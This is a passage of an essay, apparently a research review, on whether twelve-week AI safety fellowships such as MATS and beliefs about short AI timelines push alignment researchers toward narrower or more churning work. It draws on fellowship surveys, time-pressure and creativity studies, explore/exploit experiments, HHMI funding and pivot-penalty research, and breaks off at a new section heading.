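ARC's researchers have spent five years on one aim, but many people now entering alignment research get about three months for their first project. They join a fellowship that pays them and pairs them with an experienced researcher. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programmes in 2026. With so many people starting this way, the length of a first project could affect which questions the field takes up and whether anyone keeps working on them.

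MATS, a non-profit fellowship in Berkeley and London, is one of the best documented programmes. It reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers.

### How long fellows have

In summer 2023, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, according to a retrospective by Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). After the closing symposium for its winter 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) reported 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors the following summer, and about 2,200 people applied for those places, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process (2026).

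Fellows can apply to stay for an extension after the main programme, and both the extension and the share of fellows who continue have grown:

| Cohort | Fellows | Main programme | Extension | Fellows who continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 8 weeks, after a month of remote training | 4 months | 25 (42%) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10 weeks | 4 months | 36 (57%) |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 12 weeks | 6 to 12 months | about 75%, going by earlier cohorts |

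Most fellows therefore get much more than 12 weeks. If three quarters of a cohort stay for another 26 weeks, fellows spend an average of 19.5 weeks in the extension, or 62% of their total time. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) puts this share at about 60%, or higher if many fellows stay for a full year.

Most of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined last less than six months. SPAR, which is remote and part-time, usually lasts about three months. SPAR's *Research Projects* listed 137 projects for spring 2026. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley can last six months. A fellow who gets MATS's longest extension has about 15 months in total, less than half the length of a three- or four-year PhD.

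### One project, week by week

MATS gives the most detail about the first weeks for one group of mentors, who run experiments on language models. In the first week, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week, state their preferences, and start work on the chosen projects in week 2. Each fellow submits a research plan about halfway through the programme and presents a poster at the end. Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week, and each fellow can spend $2,000 a week on computing.

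Suppose a fellow wants to know whether emergent misalignment gets weaker when harmless examples are mixed with the harmful ones. The fellow could reproduce a published result in weeks 2 and 3, try a few mixtures in weeks 4 and 5, and write the plan in week 6. That leaves four weeks to repeat the experiment on other models and two to check the results and make the poster. The project fits because each training run is short and the fellow does not have to build anything new first.

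A project that begins with a vague question is much harder to fit into twelve weeks. The Anthropic researchers studying a model's "Assistant" character explored for a month or two first. A MATS fellow who did the same would have to write the research plan before knowing what the project was about. The fellowship is also too short to follow a model's users over a year, or to build a theory whose definitions may need replacing several times.

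MATS still takes fellows for slow agendas. Demski supervises some who study when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and aims to settle each fellow's topic by week 2. In twelve weeks, a fellow might prove one result or find a counterexample to a proposed definition, but could hardly repeat Demski's years of work on the underlying question. ARC also takes fellows, most of whom work on more than one project. They can do so because ARC's researchers have already divided part of their programme into separate problems. A short fellowship can therefore contribute to a long agenda if someone else has taken the time to find problems that a newcomer can solve.

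### What fellows finish

Fellows often find the main programme too short. In its retrospective on the 2024 extension, MATS reported that almost all who stayed did so to continue their research. After ten weeks, they felt they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could judge.

About 75% of the extension fellows published something, whether a paper, a forum post or a body of code. The retrospective lists 57% as having a conference paper, but in one place this is a share of those who published and in another a share of the whole cohort, so the figure for the whole cohort is either 43% or 57%. Fellows were evenly split among falling short of, meeting and exceeding their original goals. These results come from small surveys, and only 18 of the 36 fellows took part in the follow-up five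 months later.

MATS (2024) also surveyed people from its first four cohorts and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of these alumni, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. One in ten said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, suggests that publication usually comes after the main programme. Based on MATS's figures for each cohort, about 77% of respondents from earlier cohorts had published something, compared with about 36% of those from the two newest, who had had less time to do so. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that the programme's most important results, including new organisations and field-defining research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after it ends.

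Some of the complaints are about time. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that writing a proposal and preparing a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research". Another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder and the pace was slower. Rocket and colleagues noted that some mentors in 2023 told their fellows to put research ahead of the plan.

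The extension retrospective also gives an example of time lost to turnover. New fellows were extending an earlier fellow's research without knowing who that person was, and MATS estimated that an early introduction would have saved them several weeks, a large part of a ten-week programme. MATS thought its staff could make such introductions when one person managed both projects, but would find it difficult across whole cohorts.

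### What the surveys leave out

None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS was among the more open programmes. Of the alumni it surveyed in 2024, 30% said they would have come without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway.

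Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who barely got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed out. Programmes already have the application scores, and much of the information about applicants' later jobs and papers is public. Each cohort is small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data. Such a study could show whether fellowships help people start careers in AI safety, but not whether a 12-week project leads to shallower research than a longer one.

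To measure churn, somebody would have to follow the projects over time. The surveys count people, jobs and publications, so a fellow who publishes a post and then drops the subject adds to the publication rate, while one who keeps working on a hard question without publishing does not. MATS has put the winter 2026 posters online, so in 2028 a researcher could record which projects reached an answer, which ones someone continued, and which ones stopped before anyone had tested the idea properly, counting only the last group as churn.

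### The pressure to publish

Critics of short cycles can point to incentives that favour small, publishable projects. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than had said so at the start. The extension creates a similar pressure, because acceptance depends on the mentor's endorsement and on reviewers' opinions of the plan and poster. A fellow who has chosen a slow question may have little to show when applying.

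Fellows also face conference deadlines, which MATS found tended to shape what they concentrated on. It considered setting project milestones to match these deadlines. In 2024, the extension began on 1 April, and papers for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, were due on 22 May. A fellow with seven weeks to write a paper has good reason to choose a question that is already partly answered.

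Employers also tend to reward quick work. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that for technical research they strongly preferred "Iterators", who can quickly carry out experiments on an established agenda. MATS thought training people to set new agendas might be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected that within two years they would need more people who create new research paradigms, as AI takes over routine experiments. If these organisations are right, fellowships that mainly teach people to run experiments quickly are training them for work that AI will soon do.

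One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey said they had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick, tractable ones, but did not want the results to get a few upvotes and then slip "into oblivion".

These incentives are real, but none of this evidence shows that they led fellows to give up better questions. PhD students and professors also need publications. The pressure from the extension is probably modest, since MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for it. The case would be stronger if fellows with guaranteed funding chose more ambitious projects than similar fellows without it.

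### Projects as cheap trials

The case for short projects is that most research ideas fail, and it is better to find out cheaply. MATS pays each fellow $1,250 a week. A 12-week project costs up to $39,000 in stipend and computing, not counting housing, food, staff and the mentor's time. In return, the mentor learns whether an idea is promising, and both people learn whether they work well together.

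An agenda can also continue after the fellows working on it leave. Ten of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 had taken part the previous winter, and Neel Nanda has supervised about 60 fellows. If each cohort continues the last one's work, the agenda can progress for years even though only the mentor stays that long.

Maintaining this continuity takes time, because every new cohort has to learn the mentor's methods. Three weeks of learning would take up a quarter of a 12-week programme, but only 8% of the nine months that a fellow with a six-month extension has. Mentors can also overestimate how much fellows will add. In the winter of 2023–24, far more mentors expected the programme to advance their own agenda than later found that it had. When a mentor changes direction, the fellows' projects change too. Nanda, for example, now offers fellows the pragmatic approach to interpretability that Google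 DeepMind's team adopted in 2025.

Some alumni have built lasting organisations. MATS counts more than 30 organisations and research teams that alumni helped to found, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. He says founders need to know and trust each other, and the programme let them watch one another work without committing to anything. In Apollo's case, it was mainly the group of people that lasted, since the work Hobbhahn published as a fellow was about interpretability and no organisation backed it.

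Timaeus is a better example of a short programme leading to a long agenda. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was a fellow. He then helped organise two conferences, one of them on singular learning theory, which led to the agenda Timaeus now pursues. Hoogland thinks the agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

These are founders' accounts of their own success, and MATS chose to publicise them, but they do show that a two- or three-month fellowship need not commit anyone to short projects afterwards. Whether a fellow can stay with a hard question depends more on what comes after the fellowship. Of the 18 extension fellows who answered the follow-up survey in 2024, about a third were doing independent research, 22% were in a PhD programme and three had no job. An independent researcher who has to keep applying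 for short grants may find it harder to pursue a slow agenda than a PhD student would after the same 12-week fellowship. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

### Why twelve weeks?

Practical constraints explain much of the fellowship's length. Short timelines do not seem to have determined it, and MATS's retrospectives on its 2023 and 2024 programmes do not give them as a reason. Rocket and colleagues described mentors' time as the main limit on the programme and money as another that year. About a third of that cohort were students, who could take part more easily during a university summer. The US typically limited foreign visitors to three months, which is one reason MATS ran much of its extension in London.

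Employers also use the programme as a trial period, and they disagree about how long it should be. Some of those MATS interviewed said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Both groups were considering how best to assess candidates, rather than how long a good research project takes.

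As AI advanced, the programme's extension grew from four months to between six and twelve. If the fear of running out of time had set the programme's length, it should have become shorter. The main programme was only ten weeks for the autumn 2026 cohort, the first held in autumn, but MATS (2026) explained that it was moving to three cohorts a year to increase its capacity. Running more cohorts may be a response to urgency, but fellows in each cohort can still stay for a year.

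Urgency has more clearly affected how MATS evaluates itself. When a commenter suggested choosing one cohort partly at random to measure the programme's effect, Kidd replied, "We are racing against time," and said that every cohort counts. He expected AGI within a few years and worried that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants would not make any cohort worse.

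MATS could test the effect of length without giving mentors weaker fellows. It could randomly assign extensions of six or twelve months among fellows it has already accepted for an extension and who are willing to stay for either period. Two years later, reviewers who did not know which fellows had more time could compare how difficult the fellows' chosen questions were and how far the fellows got in answering them.

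## Experiments on deadlines, exploration and creative work

A twelve-week fellowship limits how long someone can spend on a question. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks urgency can harm research even without such a limit, because it changes what people let themselves think about. In a 2023 post, he argued that people worried about AI risk tend to give up "playful thinking" because it seems unrelated to alignment, and that this damages their ability to think. Richard Ngo expected a similar effect if interpretability researchers had to promise results within ten years.

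### Playful thinking as a testable claim

Most of the post is an imagined conversation with a newcomer to the field who is fascinated by animal behaviour. The newcomer has seen a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement, and wonders whether it is trying to scare off predators by looking like a group of animals. But the newcomer has mostly stopped thinking about such things to learn machine learning. Benson-Tilsen worries that the newcomer will stop being curious about anything without an obvious use, though he doesn't object to learning machine learning quickly.

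He uses "playful thinking" to mean following a thought because it is interesting, without having to justify it. One of his examples is staring at a mathematical object until it looks unfamiliar, then asking why it has to be this way. Urgent thinking means starting from a goal and working out what would help achieve it. He accepts that this can be useful, but says that it often turns into rehearsing other people's arguments, and that even the useful kind tends to crowd out playful thinking.

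He thinks a field without settled concepts especially needs people who can find good problems, and that they get practice at this from play but not from studying whatever others recommend. Play also leaves them with questions they could not have set out to invent. And since people find different things interesting, a field whose members play will cover more ideas.

Several readers said they had the same problem. One said they had learned to ask, within a few seconds of having any new idea, whether it would make a difference. The answer was nearly always "probably not", so they dropped the idea, although even very good ideas tend to look unpromising at first.

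This mechanism is plausible, but it rests on what a few people noticed about themselves. Researchers can test two parts of the argument, that a sense of urgency makes people spend less time on questions with no obvious use, and that people who do this have fewer original ideas later. Psychologists have studied similar claims for decades, though mostly in company employees and in volunteers taking short tests.

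### Time pressure at work

*Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002) describes a study of 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven US companies. Senior managers had identified the projects as needing creativity, and some lasted more than six months. At the end of each workday, participants rated the time pressure they had felt on a scale of 1 to 7 and described one event that stood out. The researchers collected 9,134 completed questionnaires and searched the descriptions for signs of creative thinking, such as a discovery, an insight or a new idea.

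On days rated 7 for pressure, people were 45% less likely to think creatively than on days with less pressure. Only about 5% of the entries showed creative thinking, so this is roughly a fall from 5% to just under 3%. More pressure on one day also went with less creative thinking on the next two. People who felt more pressure in the first week of a project showed less creative thinking over its whole first half, which lasted between three weeks and four months. Yet participants generally thought they had been more creative on days with more pressure.

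Each diary entry covered only one event, so on a hectic day a person may have reported a crisis instead of an idea they also had. A project in trouble could also cause both the pressure and the lack of ideas. Amabile and colleagues acknowledged that establishing cause and effect would take further research.

On some days, however, people thought creatively despite great pressure. When the researchers compared samples of 100 entries, they found that on those days people had been able to concentrate on one activity for much of the day and understood why the work was urgent, as if they were on a mission. On the other high-pressure days, people dealt with interruptions, group meetings and sudden changes of plan.

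Someone who believes that AI may soon endanger everyone should easily feel that their work is a mission, so alignment researchers who can protect their time may suffer less from pressure than these employees did. But this would do little for playful thinking, because Benson-Tilsen thinks total concentration on one urgent problem displaces it. In the diaries, the kind of creativity closest to play appeared on low-pressure days, when people were exploring and generating ideas instead of looking for problems to solve.

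Other workplace studies are less discouraging. Baer and Oldham (2006) collected data from 170 employees and 10 supervisors at a manufacturing organisation. They found an inverted U, with creativity highest under moderate pressure, among employees who scored high on openness to experience and whose supervisors and colleagues supported their creativity. Openness to experience is a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas. Many alignment researchers probably fit that description. If so, some urgency could help them, although the study doesn't show how much would be too much.

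*The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes* (Yuan, Wu and Xie, 2024), the largest recent review, combined 44 samples totalling 14,694 people and found almost no relationship on average between time pressure and innovative performance. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Results differed widely between studies. The correlation was −0.10 where people's tasks depended little on their teammates' tasks and 0.13 where they depended on them a lot. Six samples that measured whole teams gave a correlation of 0.25.

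A theorist who works mostly alone resembles the first of these groups, and a large interpretability team resembles the second. The correlations are small, but they suggest that urgency is more likely to harm agent foundations research than experiments run by teams.

A correlation near zero can also mean that time pressure has opposing effects on creativity that offset each other. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, followed 342 pairs of supervisors and employees and found evidence of both effects. Employees under more time pressure were more burned out, which was associated with less creativity, but they also did more to reshape their own jobs, which was associated with more creativity.

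### Fewer unusual ideas

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all creativity as one thing. In *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2023) separated radical creativity (groundbreaking ideas) from incremental creativity (small practical improvements). They expected pressure to narrow people's attention to finishing the current task. Looking for ideas outside the organisation takes a long time and may lead nowhere, so it should be one of the first things people drop.

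A study surveyed 203 employees of 41 organisations in China. Employees reported their time pressure first, and 15 days later how much they had looked for ideas inside and outside the organisation. After another 15 days, their supervisors rated their creativity. People under more pressure looked outside less (a correlation of −0.26), and those who looked outside less got lower ratings for radical creativity. Incremental creativity rose and then fell as pressure increased, because people sought the most ideas from colleagues when pressure was slightly above average.

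Pressure was linked to slightly lower radical creativity through less outside searching. Each extra point of pressure on a seven-point scale went with a creativity rating about 0.04 points lower, also on a seven-point scale, so the difference between the least and greatest possible pressure would be only about a quarter of a point. Because the study was a survey, it can't rule out that something else caused both the pressure and the narrow searching.

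Experiments can rule this out, because the experimenter decides who is under pressure. *The Double-Edged Sword of Stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025) combined the experiments on stress and creativity and found that stress reduced creative performance by 0.20 standard deviations overall. For time pressure and physical stress together, the reduction was 0.45. At that size, about two thirds of people in the relaxed group do better than the average person in the stressed group. Among adults, time pressure reduced creative performance more than any other kind of stress.

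Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, looked at time limits alone across 12 studies. In a typical test, people list as many uses as they can for a common object. Those with longer limits gave more original answers, but they did not give significantly more answers or cover significantly more categories. The most obvious ideas tend to come first, so someone who stops early may have a fairly long list with nothing surprising on it.

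The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than the workplace surveys, but a time limit in a test only takes time away, while pressure at work often comes with an important task and a good reason to try hard. That probably explains much of the difference between the laboratory, where time pressure clearly harms creative work, and companies, where its average effect is close to zero. Both kinds of study support a modest version of Benson-Tilsen's first claim, that people in a hurry search less widely.

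### When exploring less is the right choice

Searching less widely is sometimes reasonable. Suppose you can choose between two slot machines. The old one always pays £6. The new one has a 25% chance of being a machine that always pays £10 and a 75% chance of being broken and never paying anything. One play is enough to find out which.

If you have only one play left, the new machine is worth £2.50 on average and the old one £6, so you should stay with the old one. With more plays, you can try the new machine once and go back if it is broken. If n is the number of plays left, the old machine pays 6n in total. Trying the new one first pays

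**¼ × 10n + ¾ × 6(n − 1) = 7n − 4.5**

which is more than 6n once you have at least five plays left.

| Plays left | Stay with the old machine | Try the new one first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6 | £2.50 |
| 3 | £18 | £16.50 |
| 5 | £30 | £30.50 |
| 10 | £60 | £65.50 |
| 78 | £468 | £541.50 |

The machines are the same in every row, and only the number of chances to use what you learn changes. A person who explores less as the end approaches may therefore be reasoning well, so to show a bias, an experiment has to compare people's choices with the choices that would earn the most.

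People explore more when they have more choices left. Robert Wilson and colleagues (2014) tested this with the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines whose payouts vary around an unknown average. The experimenters dictate the first four choices to control what people know about each machine, then allow either one free choice or six. On the first free choice, people with six left were more likely to pick the machine they knew less about. They also chose more randomly, which is another way to learn about the machines.

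Charley Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the time available for each choice instead of the number of choices. Participants picked from four options, sometimes with no time limit and sometimes in less than half a second. When rushed, they explored uncertain options less, repeated their previous choice more often and paid less attention to which option had the best expected reward. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sensible switch to simpler strategies when there is no time for careful ones.

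Short timelines and a hectic week can both reduce exploration, but for different reasons. A researcher who thinks three years remain has fewer chances to use a discovery, so exploring less may be the right choice. If the researcher is instead too rushed to think, a calmer week would lead to more exploration, even with the same three years left.

How much researchers can explore in three years depends on how long it takes to test a new agenda. If a test takes a year, three years allow three plays, and with the slot machine's odds it is better to stay with the old agenda. If a test takes two weeks, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team hopes, three years allow 78 plays, and trying the new agenda raises the expected total by 16%. Belief in a near deadline is therefore a fair reason to turn down year-long experiments with new agendas, but a poor reason to refuse to spend an afternoon thinking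 about an unusual idea.

Two-week trials will miss some good but slow agendas. People who reason like this could also explore too little by planning only for the earliest date, which makes an experiment look less worthwhile than it is across the whole range of dates.

The other is to count only the benefit to oneself. Suppose ten researchers each have three plays left and tell each other what they find. If all ten stay with the old machine, they get £180 in total. If one tries the new machine first and the others copy any success, the expected total is £196.50, even though someone playing alone with three plays left should stay with the old one. The gain would be smaller if each person who switched needed ramp-up time. Even so, this is a good argument for Benson-Tilsen's view that a field benefits when its members follow different interests, and it holds even when time is short, as long as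 someone has time left to use the discovery.

### How far the results apply to a deadline years away

The slot machine experiments and the tests of time limits lasted minutes, and Zhang and colleagues' survey lasted a month. The longest effect in the diary study covered half a project, at most four months. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 is a very different kind of deadline, and it does not reduce the time researchers have to work today.

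Most of the evidence on time pressure applies to alignment researchers only if short timelines make their ordinary days feel rushed. This may well happen, as people may work longer hours, take on more projects or feel guilty about resting. Benson-Tilsen says newcomers also pick up a sense of urgency from those around them, even when nobody tells them to hurry. For instance, an experienced researcher might advise a newcomer to keep up other interests but become excited only when the conversation turns to preventing a catastrophe. It would be easy to check whether researchers with shorter timelines report more day-to-day pressure.

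In Zhang and colleagues' survey, pressure reduced outside searching less among people who planned well ahead. Planning the day in detail made no such difference. The questions about planning ahead covered fairly short periods, such as whether someone had goals for the entire quarter, but the finding suggests that a person can feel pressed today and still make room for work with later benefits.

A belief that AI will arrive soon could also be worse for creativity than an ordinary deadline, because researchers have less control over the date. An engineer can ask for a later delivery date, but most alignment researchers can do very little about when AI arrives. *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) combined 76 experiments and found that the less control people had over a source of stress, the less creative they were. By contrast, mild evaluation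 by others made people more creative than no evaluation, and only severe evaluation made them less so.

None of these studies provides much evidence about Benson-Tilsen's more serious claim, that giving up play damages a person's ability to think. Testing it would require measuring people's thinking after the pressure had ended, preferably after they had been under it for years. The lasting effect in the diaries is the closest evidence, but a project that was rushed in its first week was probably still rushed in its fifth, so continuing pressure could explain the effect without any lasting damage. Yuan and colleagues included one study that followed scientists and engineers for five years, but it dates from 1972 and their published totals do not report its results separately.

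The claim is also hard to test in practice. Benson-Tilsen warns that people who play because it will make them better at alignment are not really playing, since they are still justifying everything by its usefulness. An experimenter who told researchers to play and then asked what they had achieved would spoil the play. A fairer test would be to give randomly chosen researchers free time, never ask them to account for it, and compare the originality of their ordinary work a year or two later.

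The manufacturer 3M has long had a policy that, according to Amabile and colleagues, let its research scientists spend 15% of the working week on whatever interested them, even if it had nothing to do with their assigned projects. If that time produced nothing useful, the scientists would have to be about 18% more productive in the other 85% to make up for it, which is a large gain to expect. Benson-Tilsen would reject the calculation, because he thinks most people are far from their limits and would put in more effort if they had something they wanted to think hard about. He is probably wrong about people who already work every waking hour, but he may be right about most others.

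### Whether pressure makes people switch

The laboratory results suggest that people with less time change direction less often, the opposite of what we would expect if short timelines caused churn directly. People with fewer choices left were less likely to try the machine they knew less about, and people with less time for each choice were more likely to repeat the last one. The employees Zhang and colleagues studied also stayed closer to what their own organisation already knew when under pressure.

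The diary study did find that people moved between more activities on high-pressure days. But these were tasks within a single day, and a researcher can be interrupted every day and still work on the same agenda for ten years.

The slot-machine experiments leave out two good reasons for changing agendas. First, a familiar machine keeps paying until the last play, whereas a theory is worth nothing unless somebody finishes it in time. Second, each machine's average payout stayed the same throughout a game, but new models and forecasts can change which agenda looks best. If alignment researchers do pivot often, such changes are a more likely cause than the feeling of being short of time.

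The evidence better supports the prediction that researchers under time pressure will do narrower work. They would stay on familiar questions, read less outside their own area and produce fewer surprising ideas. This could go unnoticed for years because the field might publish as many papers as before. In the tests of time limits, people in a hurry had about as many ideas as everyone else.

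## Studies of scientists given more time and scientists who change fields

Laboratory studies of exploration last minutes, but a research agenda takes years. Economists and data scientists have tracked working scientists for long enough to see what happens when a funder gives them more time, or when they leave a subject they know well. These scientists worked in fields other than alignment, and most of the studies use citation counts to evaluate research.

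### Longer terms and tolerance of failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant ended. He had them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work.

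In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied whether scientists take more risks of this kind when their funder tolerates failure. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew after poor results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and normally renews them at least once. Its first review is lenient. About 16% of its investigators lost their appointment at the end of the first term and 28% of the rest at the end of the second, and how much they had published affected only the second decision. The institute gives anyone it drops two more years of funding.

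Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH for funding. The investigators were already ahead at the start, with an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences, compared with 3.7 for the prizewinners.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, training, gender and type of laboratory. They removed 49 people who had no comparable scientist in the other group, then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled investigators. A prizewinner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They then compared the change in each group's output from before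 the appointments to after, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in ability.

By this method, appointment increased the number of papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 215%. The investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. They moved further from their old topics than the prizewinners did, and the topics they moved to were slightly newer.

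For three years after the appointments, the two groups produced highly cited papers at about the same rate. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. Some of them told the researchers that they had waited for their first renewal before trying anything very different.

The main weakness is that the institute did not appoint investigators at random, and its panel may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do their best work. Future investigators' output was already rising just before they were appointed. Azoulay and colleagues reply that picking rising stars would not also have led to more failures. But picking talented risk-takers could have led to both more successes and more failures. The investigators also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from longer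 terms and how much from money, freedom or better feedback.

People who want alignment researchers to stay with one agenda should be careful about citing this study. The institute let its investigators drop a failing approach without asking anyone, and they used their freedom to change topics. The results support patient funding, but a ten-year grant tied to a single agenda would lack that freedom, which was one of the programme's main features.

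A long grant may also have little effect if the researcher doesn't count on its later years. The essay *Surface Areas in Technoscience (Part 1)* describes a scientist with a ten-year award from a foundation that changes its strategy every three years and can cancel payments at will. The scientist will plan only three years ahead. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years might do the same even with a secure grant.

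### The pivot penalty

The largest study of changing direction is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill, Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It covers about 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020 and more than a million patents.

Hill and colleagues measure how far a researcher has moved by looking at which journals their papers cite. They count the citations to each journal in a new paper, do the same for the researcher's earlier work, and treat each set of counts as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per journal. The size of the pivot is

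**pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors**

Cosine similarity is 1 when the new paper cites journals in the same proportions as the earlier papers, which gives a pivot of 0. It is 0 when they have no cited journals in common, which gives a pivot of 1. If someone's earlier papers cite journals A and B equally and the new one cites B and C equally, the similarity and the pivot are both ½.

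The further researchers moved, the less impact their papers had. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The decline appears in nearly every field, at every career stage, and in small and large teams, and it has become steeper over the past five decades.

Researchers may change fields because their old work is going badly, in which case they would have done poorly anyway. To address this, Hill and colleagues looked at outside events that gave researchers a reason to move, such as the retraction of someone else's paper that the researchers had relied on. They still found a substantial penalty for moving, which makes it less likely that the penalty only reflects weaker researchers moving more.

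*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), written for The Unjournal about an earlier version of the paper, praises the data and the breadth of the method but suggests that the benefits of pivoting need more attention. It also raises the timing of rewards as an alternative explanation, since early citation counts will overstate the penalty if unfamiliar work takes longer to win recognition. Measuring distance by journals can also miss a pivot, because someone can take up a very different question while reading the same journals.

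Some of the penalty may come from how other people judge newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to PhD programmes are penalised for changing fields, even though they don't yet have much reputation or expertise to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this penalty. But doubts about these applicants had some basis, since those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their field, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

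The study doesn't show how long the penalty lasts, which would be the most useful number for alignment researchers. It compares each paper with the researcher's past work, so once somebody has written several papers on a new subject, the next one counts as a small pivot. The drop from 7.4% to 2.2% therefore describes work done soon after a large move and can't be converted into months of ramp-up time.

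### Pivoting in a pandemic

In early 2020 scientists faced a grave and urgent problem that most of them had never worked on, as many alignment researchers believe they do now. Roughly a third of the scientists surveyed for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* worked on COVID-19 that year. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* reports that scientists who published on COVID-19 came even from fields remote from the disease.

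Hill and colleagues found that researchers in all fields moved unusually far from their previous work to study COVID-19. They also found that the impact of these researchers' papers fell steeply the farther they moved, as it did in other research, despite the urgency of the problem and the attention it received.

In the survey, scientists who switched to work on COVID-19 reported almost no change in how many papers they published or submitted, or how many projects they started. But across the whole sample, the share starting no new projects rose from about 9% in 2019 to 27% in 2020. This comparison does not show that switching protected anyone's output, because scientists whose laboratories had to close may also have been the least able to switch.

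Many machine learning researchers built models to help doctors detect COVID-19, or predict how ill a patient would become, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for such studies from the first nine months of 2020. The search returned 2,212 papers, of which 319 were relevant after a full reading. Only 61 documented their methods well enough for a detailed review, and none of the models in those 61 was of potential clinical use.

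The reported results often looked excellent, with some models classifying up to 99% of X-rays correctly. But 47 of the 61 papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. One paper that claimed to use outside data had tested its model on images from the training data. Several used scans of children as the healthy comparison group, so a model could score well by learning to tell children from adults. Public image collections often gave no way to confirm that the patients had COVID-19.

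*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* confirms this danger by showing that models built in the same way owed most of their performance to accidental differences between the sets of images they were trained on. Testing on outside data did not always reveal the problem, because the same differences could appear there too. Alignment researchers face a similar risk when a method passes a test on current models for a reason that won't hold for later ones.

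Researchers' lack of knowledge about the new subject contributed to the failures. *From Hume to Wuhan* blames it for how they framed the problem, and Roberts and colleagues recommend that clinicians and data analysts work side by side. However, nobody compared the newcomers' models with those of specialists in medical imaging, who were also working in a hurry, so haste and poor data may have contributed as much as pivoting did.

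Vaccine researchers had far more success. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences* credits the rapid mobilisation of scientists with producing vaccines in record time. But many of the most important contributors were already working on closely related problems. The mRNA vaccines built on years of research into mRNA and other coronaviruses, much of which had seemed far from urgent. A researcher with short timelines could take this as a reason to pivot to a problem close to what they already know. The vaccines are also a good example of slow work becoming valuable in an emergency.

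The mobilisation disrupted other research. By July 2020, sponsors had suspended about 1,200 clinical trials, and top clinical journals published fewer papers on other subjects as papers on COVID-19 increased. Some of those trials would have stopped anyway because hospitals were full or closed to visitors.

The pandemic was also easier to learn from than the arrival of transformative AI is likely to be. A trial could show within months whether a vaccine prevented illness, and people could then use the vaccines that worked and ignore the rest. Thousands of poor papers did little to undermine that success. Alignment has no comparable test for a system more capable than the people testing it, so bad, hurried work could survive longer and mislead those who rely on it.

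### When a penalty is worth paying

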